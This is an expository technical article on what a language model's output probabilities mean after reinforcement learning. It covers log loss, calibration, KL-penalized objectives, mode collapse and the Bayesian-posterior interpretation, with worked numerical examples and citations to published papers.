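# What a language model's output probabilities mean after reinforcement learning

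## What a token probability is, before and after reinforcement learning

A language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next piece of text is. Developers first fit these probabilities to an enormous body of existing text, a stage called pretraining, which produces a base model. Later stages adjust the probabilities for another purpose, such as helpful answers or correct mathematics, often through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. A probability of 0.6 on some word has a fairly clear meaning in a base model, but its meaning after reinforcement learning is disputed. This matters to anyone who wants to judge a model's confidence from its outputs.

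### From text to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the network computes one score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$P(x_t = v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Exponentiating the network's scores makes them all positive, and dividing each result by their total makes them add up to 1. To write text, the software draws a token from the resulting distribution, appends it and runs the network again. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

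Temperature is a setting used when sampling tokens. The software divides all logits by a number $T$ before the softmax, so a low $T$ favours the most likely tokens and a high $T$ makes the probabilities more equal. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at $T = 1$ have probabilities of roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$. Changing $T$ does not change the network, so Lambert's *Course Prereqs*, a set of slides that accompanies his online textbook on post-training, distinguishes the model's distribution from the procedure that samples from it. "The model's probability" normally means the value at $T = 1$.

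### What pretraining fits the numbers to

At each position in the training text, pretraining charges the model the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This charge is the log loss, also known as cross-entropy. A token to which the model gave 0.5 costs 0.69; one to which it gave 0.01 costs 4.6. Now suppose that the next token really follows a distribution $p$ and the model reports $q$. The average charge splits in two:

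$$-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The entropy, $H(p)$, measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $q$ is from $p$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so the expected loss is lowest when $q$ equals $p$.

Statisticians call a scoring method with this property a proper scoring rule. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) lists both log loss and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A proper rule is strictly proper if only the true probability achieves the best expected score. Under such a rule, the best language model matches the true next-token distribution at every position, as *Language Generation with Strictly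 Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) explains. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) derives the same optimum for cross-entropy, but notes that finite data, imperfect optimization and the limits of the network keep training from reaching it.

Suppose a model cannot tell the questions in some class apart. Each question has one right answer, which is A for 60% of the questions, B for 30% and C for 10%. Suppose also that in the training text the right answer always follows the question. The best a base model can then do is to give 0.6 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.1 to C on every question in the class, for an average log loss of 0.90. A model that gave 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 would still favour A, but its loss would be higher, at 1.00, because it is overconfident.

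This example depends on the assumption about the training text, because pretraining matches how often things follow in text, which can differ from how often they happen or are true. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates the difference with a coin toss. If writers report heads more often than coins land heads, a perfect language model reproduces the frequency in the writing. The paper also cites work which found that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention a banana's colour when it is yellow. A base model's 0.6 therefore has a definite meaning, as a prediction of how often a token comes next in that context in the corpus.

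### What reinforcement learning optimizes instead

Developers often don't want a model to match its corpus. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should be aware of it but not assert it in half of its answers. Reinforcement learning deals with this by treating the model as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Usually a single reward arrives at the end of the response, so there is no "correct next token" from which to compute a log loss.

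In its common form the training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts $x$. Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $y$ a response drawn from it and $r$ the reward. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, in many pipelines one that has already learned from example answers. The second term is the KL penalty, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much a departure from the reference model costs.

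In the example with answers A, B and C, let the reward be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the base model be the reference. A policy that keeps the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an average reward of 0.46 per question. Changing them to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 raises the average to 0.53, at a KL divergence of 0.09. With $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is less than 0.01, so the same change that made the log loss worse raises the objective from 0.46 to about 0.52.

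Pretraining and reinforcement learning adjust token probabilities in much the same way. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes both with one formula, in which a weight sets how strongly training pushes on each token's log probability. In pretraining, the tokens come from the corpus and the weight is always 1, while in basic reinforcement learning, the tokens come from the model's own responses and the reward sets the weight.

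The two main kinds of training differ in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. Its score approximates human judgement and can be wrong, especially on text unlike its training data. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the KL penalty therefore keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate, and it also prevents the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

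Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check on the response. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the term. For grade-school mathematics, a program extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the known solution. A match earns 10 points and anything else earns 0. The final version of the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, used $\beta = 0.05$, which would amount to a weight of only 0.005 if the reward ran from 0 to 1. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way to train reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

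When a checker replaces a learned judge, developers have less reason to keep the policy close to the starting model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many RLVR set-ups turn off the KL penalty entirely, and Damani and colleagues did so in their experiments. Any interpretation of the probabilities that relies on the penalty may not apply to models trained this way.

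Two families of methods optimize the objective. The first, policy-gradient training, samples responses from the current model, scores them, and updates the model so that responses with above-average reward become more likely and those with below-average reward become less likely. It then repeats the process with samples from the updated model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of response pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring each probability against the reference model's. It needs no separate reward model because the KL-penalized objective has a known solution, which lets DPO use the ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability in place of the reward.

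### Three numbers that pass for the model's confidence

Suppose a reasoning model answers A to one of the questions from the example. We can measure its confidence in at least three ways, and after reinforcement learning they can give very different numbers.

Answer-token probability is the probability the model gives to its answer token, such as "A", when it writes it. The reasoning before that token may already have concluded "so it must be A", in which case the probability can be 0.99 even if the reasoning was weak. If the answer has several tokens, researchers have to choose how to combine their probabilities. Damani and colleagues average them.

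Answer share is the fraction of many sampled responses that end in the same answer. Run the model 100 times, and perhaps 60 responses end in A. The relation between the two numbers is easiest to see in a formula. If $c$ stands for a chain of reasoning, the total probability that the model ends on answer $a$ is

$$\Pr(a \mid x) = \sum_c \pi(c \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, c)$$

Answer-token probability is the last factor, $\pi(a \mid x, c)$, for the one chain the model wrote. Answer share estimates the sum over all chains. It also combines different wordings of the same answer, which have separate token probabilities. Wagner and Abend make the same correction by adding up the probabilities of all strings that refer to one event. For a base model that answers immediately with a single token, the two numbers are equal apart from sampling noise.

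Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes out, as in "I am 80% sure", using tokens like any others. The model might write "80%" with a token probability of 0.35, which measures how likely it was to write that phrase, not how likely the answer is to be right. Wagner and Abend note that stated probabilities for rival answers need not add up to 1, whereas softmax guarantees that token probabilities do.

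So one answer might come with three different numbers, such as 0.99, 0.60 and 0.80. The claim that "the model is overconfident" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which number it is about.

### Calibration and ranking

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), for which the best value is zero. To compute it, they sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

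AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A model can have either of these properties without the other. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives a confidence of 0.95 on five of them and gets four right, and gives 0.85 on the other five and gets one right. The answers with higher confidence are more often correct, but the confidence values are far too high. Changing 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.85 to 0.20 fixes the calibration and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the model instead gave 0.50 on all ten questions and got the same five right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence could not be used to rank the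 answers.

| Confidence on the ten questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on five, 0.85 on five | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 on five, 0.20 on five | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 on all ten | 0 | 0.50 |

Something close to the top row happens in practice. Damani and colleagues used RLVR to train a model with 7 billion parameters on a version of HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They had removed the relevant paragraphs from some questions. The trained model answered 63% correctly. Its answer-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36. These results are consistent with probabilities close to 1 on nearly every question, with small differences that still carried information about which answers were correct. Researchers disagree about whether to call these remaining differences confidence.

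### Five views of what the numbers mean

The main readings of a language model's probabilities after reinforcement learning are these:

1. They predict nothing, because a policy's probabilities say how often to take an action and there is no longer a frequency that they ought to match.
2. They are a Bayesian posterior, in which the reference model supplies the prior and the reward plays the part of the evidence.
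3. They encode expected reward, which one can recover by comparing the trained policy's probabilities with the reference model's.
4. They still carry the confidence that pretraining put there, in a distorted form that may rank answers well and that a correction might repair.
5. They can become predictive again if the reward includes a proper scoring rule, as when Damani and colleagues add a Brier score for the model's stated confidence to the reward for a correct answer.

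## The view that the probabilities no longer predict anything

People who hold this view point out that log loss trains a base model to match its probabilities to frequencies in text. A reward for correct answers alone does not train the model to preserve that match.

### Why expected reward favours a single answer

Take again the questions whose right answer is A for 60%, B for 30% and C for 10%, and which the model cannot tell apart. If the policy answers with probabilities $q_A$, $q_B$ and $q_C$, its expected reward is

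$$J = 0.6\,q_A + 0.3\,q_B + 0.1\,q_C$$

This expression is linear because it multiplies each probability by a constant and adds the results. Moving one percentage point of probability from B to A therefore adds 0.003 to the reward, whether A's probability is 0.1 or 0.98. Since moving probability to A always increases the reward, the best policy gives A a probability of 1. Always answering A yields a reward of 0.6, while answering in proportion to the true chances yields only 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46.

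Under log loss, the benefit of moving probability from B to A shrinks as $q_A$ grows. A small increase in $q_A$ lowers the expected loss at the rate $0.6/q_A$, and the matching decrease in $q_B$ raises it at the rate $0.3/q_B$. The two effects cancel when the ratios are equal. Only the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 make the ratios equal for all three answers and add up to 1.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Expected reward | Expected log loss |
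|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.59 | 1.85 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | infinite |

The two objectives rank these policies in opposite orders. The last policy has infinite log loss because it gives zero probability to answers that are sometimes right.

The difference comes from what each objective scores. Wagner and Abend (2026) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that a reward applies to a single output, not to a distribution. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether the policy gave it a probability of 0.02 or 0.98. Log loss would be much higher in the first case.

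The reward-maximizing policy also discards information. It would answer A every time whether the true chances were 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 or 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, so nobody could recover the chances from its probabilities. If A and B were each right half the time, every split of the probability between them would give an average reward of 0.5, so the objective would not determine the split.

The same reasoning applies to whole responses. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) contrasts a generative model, which should capture a varied distribution, with a policy, which should choose the best action. If one response has the highest reward, the optimal policy gives it probability 1. If several tie, the policy spreads its probability over only those. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse, and cite work that observed its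 symptoms, such as repetitive and less fluent text, in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation.

Korbak and colleagues rule out poor exploration and a faulty reward as explanations for collapse. Poor exploration means that training never samples the better responses, but the optimum would be the same even if training sampled every possible response equally often. Even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, the optimum would put all the probability on the top response. They also note that a collapsed model no longer produces the full distribution that lets people measure its uncertainty, which matters where mistakes have serious consequences.

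For a reasoning model, the argument applies most directly to the answer share. The optimal policy ends every response in A, but it may get there by many different chains of reasoning, so tokens in the middle of a chain can have probabilities well below 1 even at the optimum. Those probabilities have no target value either, since any mixture of chains that end in A earns the same reward.

### One coin, three distributions

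Wagner and Abend make the argument more general by asking what a probability is supposed to match in the first place. Their example is again a coin toss, here with a coin that favours heads. To put numbers on it, suppose that it lands heads 60% of the time and that writers report heads in 70% of their accounts. Three different probabilities of the word "heads" are then correct, each for a different task:

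- 0.7, if the model should continue text as people write it;
- 0.6, if the model should give the chance of the event;
- 1, if the model should guess an unseen toss and be right as often as possible.

The value of 1 is the probability of guessing "heads", and it looks wrong only if it is read as the coin's chance of landing heads. A guesser who says "heads" with probability $q$ has an accuracy of $0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$, which is highest at $q = 1$. Always saying "heads" is right 60% of the time, compared with 52% for saying it 60% of the time. Statisticians call the rule of always picking the most likely option the Bayes optimal classifier, and no other rule makes fewer errors on average. A person who knew the coin's bias and earned a dollar for each correct call would also always say "heads", without believing that tails was impossible.

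Wagner and Abend express this by treating text as the work of a speaker with beliefs and aims. The speaker's guesses match the chances of events if the speaker's belief is correct and the speaker picks guesses at random in proportion to that belief. A speaker who wants to be accurate has no reason to pick guesses this way, so the output probabilities can be far from the event's chance even when the belief is exactly right.

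This part of the argument does not depend on reinforcement learning. If the training text contains guesses by people who always name the most likely outcome, a base model with a perfect log loss will also give "heads" a probability of 1 after a request for a guess. It is still predicting text, but the text records guesses rather than coin tosses. But Wagner and Abend note that people tend to add randomness to their choices, even when making predictions, so the question format probably affects a base model less than this ideal case suggests. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers pushes a model directly towards the ideal case.

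### What the argument says against current research practice

If the three distributions differ, a study that compares one with another will find a gap even in a perfect model. Wagner and Abend argue that several well-known papers make such comparisons.

Hu and Levy (2023) compared two ways to get a next-word probability from a model. One is to give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and read off the probability of "are". The other is to quote the same words and ask which word is most likely to follow. Hu and Levy held that a perfect model would give identical distributions in both cases. Critics object that the question has a single best reply. If "are" is the most frequent continuation, its probability as a reply should be close to 1, whatever its frequency in text. This criticism seems right, because continuing a text and answering a question about it are different tasks.

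Proponents of this view also object to using generation probability as a measure of confidence. Yona and colleagues (2024) compared how decisively models word their answers with how probable those answers were, and concluded that models convey their uncertainty poorly. Their example was a person's date of birth. One model might state the date flatly while another adds that it is not sure. If both aim at accuracy, both should give their best date every time, so a high generation probability doesn't indicate which is more likely to be right. On this view, the second model's hedge may be appropriate.

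Wagner and Abend extend the criticism to much of the literature on calibration. Many papers treat a model's output probabilities as its confidence, find them too high and report that instruction tuning, which trains a model on example responses to requests, has damaged calibration. Wagner and Abend call this a category error because output probability and confidence "were never supposed to coincide". For the same reason, they object that a theorem by Kalai and Vempala (2024), which gives a minimum rate of false statements for calibrated models, treats calibration as a suitable standard for generated text.

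Wagner and Abend find a related mistake in proposals that a model's answers should mirror the spread of opinion in a population. In a 2022 survey of American adults, about 10% said the Earth was flat. A model that sampled its answers in those proportions would tell one user in ten, with full confidence, that the Earth is flat. This approach also treats the share of people who hold a belief as the probability that the belief is true. Wagner and Abend prefer a response that describes the range of opinion and the evidence, and such a response can have a probability of 1.

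They count the common finding of overconfidence as evidence for their framework, since a model that concentrates probability on its best guess will give that guess more probability than its chance of being right. The finding fits, but it would also fit a model whose confidence was still informative after training but inflated, or one whose estimate of its own accuracy was simply too high. Checking whether the inflated probabilities still vary with correctness would distinguish these explanations. If a model always gave its best guess a probability of exactly 1, those probabilities could not rank its answers, yet the HotpotQA model described earlier had an AUROC of 0.72.

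### "Goodness" instead of probability

An early statement of the view appears in a reader's comment on Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. According to the commenter, a base model predicts tokens, but a fine-tuned model's distribution expresses "some 'goodness' relative to the fine-tuning". On this view, a token with a higher number is a better continuation in some opaque sense, but not necessarily a more probable one. The commenter allowed that next-token probability might still play a part.

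The comment captures the change from matching text to earning reward, but it is too broad because it makes the same claim about supervised fine-tuning on example responses. That training uses log loss, so the model still learns to predict how often each token follows the preceding text in the examples, even if the examples are a poor guide to the world.

"Goodness" is also a doubtful name for what reward maximization produces. In the running example, B is right three times as often as C, but the optimal policy gives both a probability of zero. Its probabilities identify the best answer but don't measure how good the others are. They can reflect degrees of goodness only if something, such as a KL penalty, keeps the policy from fully maximizing reward.

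A reply in the same discussion argued that people don't know what either kind of model has learned to do. They know only the training objective, which is log loss for base models and an estimate of reward for models trained with reinforcement learning. This weakens any inference from the objective alone to the meaning of the outputs, for both kinds of model.

The claim that the probabilities predict nothing is also slightly false if taken literally. When a policy assigns a token a probability of 0.98, the software has exactly a 98% chance of drawing that token at temperature 1. But this is true by construction, whatever the facts about the question. Defenders of the view say that a policy's probability cannot turn out wrong, as a prediction in the ordinary sense can.

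### How far the argument reaches

The linearity argument leaves out the KL penalty. With the penalty, the best policy gives nonzero probability to every answer that had nonzero probability under the reference model. A defender of the view can reply that many RLVR set-ups turn the penalty off, and that where it is on, it prevents collapse but doesn't restore the match between the model's probabilities and the true chances. In the running example, the best policy under the penalty always gives A a probability above 0.6.

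The argument also describes the end point of training, which real training does not reach. For a policy that chooses among three answers by a softmax, the slope of the expected reward with respect to an answer's logit $z_a$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_a} = q_a\,(r_a - J)$$

where $r_a$ is the answer's chance of being right. At the starting probabilities, the slope for A is 0.6 × (0.60 − 0.46) = 0.084. Once the policy has reached 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 0.008, less than a tenth as steep. Progress slows as the policy approaches certainty, so training stops with some probability left on the other answers.

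A defender of this view can reply that the probability at which training stops has no meaning of its own. One run might end with 0.8 on A and a longer run with 0.98, although A is right 60% of the time in both cases. The difference reflects the number and size of the updates. Training in this example also pushes the probability of A upwards from the first update, so the policy moves away from 0.6 and never back towards it. This is a strong argument against taking the probabilities at face value, but a weaker one against comparing them across questions, because a model may move faster towards certainty on questions where one answer is clearly better.

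The most serious gap in the argument is that an objective's rewards don't fully determine what a trained network contains. Linearity shows that rewarding correct answers does not encourage predictive probabilities, but it does not show that training removes those learned in pretraining. Reinforcement learning starts from a network that already distinguishes likely answers from unlikely ones, and choosing the best answer depends on that distinction. Traces of the distinction could therefore survive in the output probabilities.

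Wagner and Abend can accept most of this. Their account separates a speaker's belief from the speaker's choice of words, so it allows a model to retain a sound estimate that its token probabilities do not show. They also grant that output probabilities might match the chances of events by coincidence, but see no general reason to expect it. The remaining dispute is partly about the burden of proof. A base model's training objective gives a reason to trust its probabilities, at least as predictions of text, but anyone who wants to use a policy's probabilities as confidence has to test them against outcomes, for that model and that kind of question.

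Wagner and Abend propose relying instead on stated confidence, which they call second-order prediction. If the question is "What is the chance of heads?" and the correct answer is "60%", a model that writes "60%" with probability 1 gives the best response and also forecasts correctly. They concede that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, and that listing probabilities becomes impractical when the possible outputs are long. They attribute these problems to the model's knowledge or reasoning, which they think better training can improve. But that training has to score the stated probability, because a reward that checks only the answer is the same whether the model writes "95%" or "60%".

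## The view that they are a Bayesian posterior

With a KL penalty, the objective has a single best policy, which takes the form of a Bayesian update that multiplies a prior probability by the weight of some evidence. Korbak and colleagues therefore conclude that Bayesian inference describes RLHF better than reward maximization does. On this view, a trained model's probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, updated with the reward as evidence.

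### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The lower half of this fraction is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all responses need not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, makes it one:

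$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on the policy. It is a penalty that is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the one policy that maximizes the objective. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof for any reward with an upper bound.

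Bayes' rule has the same shape. The probability of a hypothesis $h$ after seeing evidence $e$ is

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(h)\,P(e \mid h)}{P(e)}$$

The hypotheses are the possible responses. The reference model supplies the prior $P(h)$, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ replaces $P(e \mid h)$, and $Z$ replaces $P(e)$. Training then amounts to variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that cannot be computed directly. It adjusts a distribution within a manageable family, here the distributions the network can express, to minimize its divergence from the posterior.

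Korbak and colleagues wrote that few people understood why RLHF included the penalty. On their account, the penalty changes the goal from finding one best response to matching a whole distribution. Developers first define a target distribution and then approximate it, and they can fail at either step. Reinforcement learning is one method for the second step, and rejection sampling is another. Rejection sampling draws responses from the reference model and discards the unacceptable ones, which samples from a posterior without any training.

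They support this reading by comparing reward maximization without a KL term, which degenerates, with generative distributional control, which gets results comparable to RLHF. Generative distributional control minimizes a divergence from a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They infer that RLHF works because it matches a distribution. This argument is about why RLHF works, and it doesn't settle what a probability of 0.8 in the finished model is a probability of.

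### What the posterior is about

The factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ can be read as the probability of some evidence only if it never exceeds 1. Subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward ensures this. It leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged because it multiplies both the numerator and $Z$ by the same constant. If the reward is 1 for right responses and 0 for wrong ones, the factor after subtraction is 1 for a right response and $e^{-1/\beta}$ for a wrong one.

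We can picture a judge who passes every right response and passes a wrong one with probability $e^{-1/\beta}$, which is 0.37 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.00005 for $\beta = 0.1$. The posterior is then the probability that the reference model's response was $y$, given that the judge passed it. This is a posterior over texts, and the hypothesis need not be a claim about the world. The same formula applies if the reward is for politeness.

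Even if "good" means "correct", this probability differs from the chance that an answer is true. In the running example, suppose the reference model answers 100 questions and says A 60 times, B 30 times and C 10 times. On average, 36 of the As, 9 of the Bs and 1 of the Cs are right. A strict judge therefore passes 46 responses, and 36 of them, or 78%, say A, although A is right on only 60% of the questions. The share is higher than 60% because it depends on both how often the reference model says A and how often A is right, and both favor A.

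### The effect of β

The penalized objective gives another set of numbers. The model cannot distinguish these questions, so the objective averages each answer's reward over them before taking the exponential. The average rewards are therefore 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same as the reference probabilities. For $\beta = 1$, the unscaled weight of A is $0.6 \times e^{0.6} = 1.09$. The weights of B and C are 0.40 and 0.11, and dividing by the total of 1.61 gives the second row of the table.

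| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.608 | 0.295 | 0.096 |
| 1 | 0.680 | 0.252 | 0.069 |
| 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.024 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The questions, the reference model and the rewards are the same in every row. An engineer who changes $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the "posterior" probability of A from 0.68 to 0.975 without learning anything about the questions.

This is the weakest point of the view if we want to read the probabilities as beliefs. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the strength of the evidence depends on facts about the world, such as how often a medical test gives a false positive, so data can show that we have it wrong. In the objective, $\beta$ sets how much reward justifies a given departure from the reference model, although one could defend a value of $\beta$ as a testable estimate of how reliable the reward is. Korbak and colleagues concede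 that their perspective is little help in choosing such settings. They also note that it does not explain why, in RLHF experiments, the average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

For rewards of 1 and 0, Dymetman suggests that developers choose the fraction of responses that should be valid and calculate $\beta$ from it. To get 90% valid responses, $\beta$ must be about 0.23 if 10% of the base model's responses are valid, and about 0.45 if half are. The same $\beta$ can therefore produce very different fractions of valid responses in two models. His proposal gives $\beta$ a clear interpretation, but developers still have to choose the fraction.

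### Equally rewarded answers keep their odds

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

If two responses earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so their odds are the same as in the reference model for any value of $\beta$. Suppose that A and B are both accepted as answers to a different question, C is not, and the reference probabilities are again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The best policy makes A twice as likely as B for every $\beta$. $\beta$ affects only how much probability remains on C, which is 0.04 for $\beta = 1$ and about 0.000005 for $\beta = 0.1$.

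As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probabilities approach 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model. It is the base model's distribution with the invalid responses removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. Of all distributions that produce only valid responses, it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

The Bayesian view is most convincing here, because a probability in the filtered model has a definite meaning that does not depend on $\beta$. The 0.67 is the share of the base model's valid responses that say A, and anyone can check it by sampling from the base model and discarding the invalid ones. But it still describes what the base model tends to write. It cannot be the chance that A is right, since A and B are both right.

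### The objection that the target itself is too narrow

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues accept the formula for the best policy but criticize the distribution it describes. They argue that with common settings this distribution puts most of its probability on a single region of high reward, so even a perfectly trained policy would lack variety.

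One cause is the exponential, which magnifies small differences in reward when $\beta$ is small. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.001$, a common value according to GX-Chen and colleagues, the best policy makes the better response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. The other cause is that the best policy keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded responses. If the reference model writes one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the best policy, and lowering $\beta$ does not change that ratio.

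When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, $\beta$ determines which is more likely under the best policy. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the first response has a reward of 0.75 and the second a reward of 1, but the reference model makes the first about 6.7 times as likely. The two are equally likely under the best policy when $\beta$ is about 0.13. The first is more likely only when $\beta$ is higher, because a higher $\beta$ gives the reference probabilities more weight relative to the rewards.

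*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL penalties prevent collapse, in the sense that every response keeps some probability. This appears to contradict the earlier result, but the two are compatible because they use different standards for collapse. In the running example with $\beta = 0.01$, the probability of B is about 0.00000000000005, which is consistent with the proof but too small for B to appear in a sample in practice.

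Changing the penalty does not avoid the problem either. The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is called the reverse KL; the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, is reputed to keep probability on everything that the reference model might write. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward penalty leads to a different best policy, which can also be narrow. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that, under the forward penalty, the total probability of all strategies except the best is at most $\beta$ times the share that the reference model gave them, divided by the smallest gap in reward. In the running example with $\beta = 0.01$, this limit is 0.01 × 0.4 / 0.3, or about 0.013, so the policy is still narrow, though far less so than under the reverse penalty.

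GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. Across a range of values for $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model had favoured. The formula predicts that equal rewards preserve the base model's odds, so unless those odds were already extreme, the training process must have contributed to the collapse.

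A defender of the Bayesian view can accept a narrow target distribution, because strong evidence produces a concentrated posterior and choosing a small $\beta$ amounts to treating the evidence as strong. GX-Chen and colleagues themselves describe KL-penalized training as matching a target distribution. Their criticism is a reason to choose the target more carefully. It also means that a probability near 1 may reflect little more than a small $\beta$.

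### Why training can miss the posterior

The formula describes the best policy among all possible distributions, but training can only reach those that the network can represent. Dymetman argues that this matters most when $\beta$ is small. For two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and a reward of 1 or 0, the difference in the objective is

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = (\mu' - \mu) - \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

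where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the fractions of valid responses. As $\beta$ shrinks, even a small advantage in validity outweighs any difference in closeness to the base model. One of Dymetman's examples has five possible outputs, three of them valid. A policy that closely resembles the filtered model is valid 93% of the time, while another puts 88% of its probability on one output and is valid 98% of the time. From his figures, the second policy has the higher objective once $\beta$ falls below about 0.06.

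A network can easily memorize one valid response. Reproducing the filtered model is harder because the network must get the probabilities right at every point where valid responses diverge, and some networks cannot do this. Dymetman therefore expects a small $\beta$ to push training towards a few memorized responses, even though it moves the theoretical target closer to the filtered model.

Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, that are valid if the first and last tokens match. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot represent the filtered model. With $\beta = 0.2$, it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With $\beta = 0.1$, it puts 97% on 000 alone, although the filtered model gives about 49% to the six valid sequences whose middle token differs from the other two. A policy that could represent the filtered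 model also collapsed when trained from the base model with a small $\beta$, but starting from a solution for a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the problem. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, and a model with 27 possible outputs is weak evidence about large networks. Still, the example shows that a trained policy's probabilities can be far from the posterior that the objective defines.

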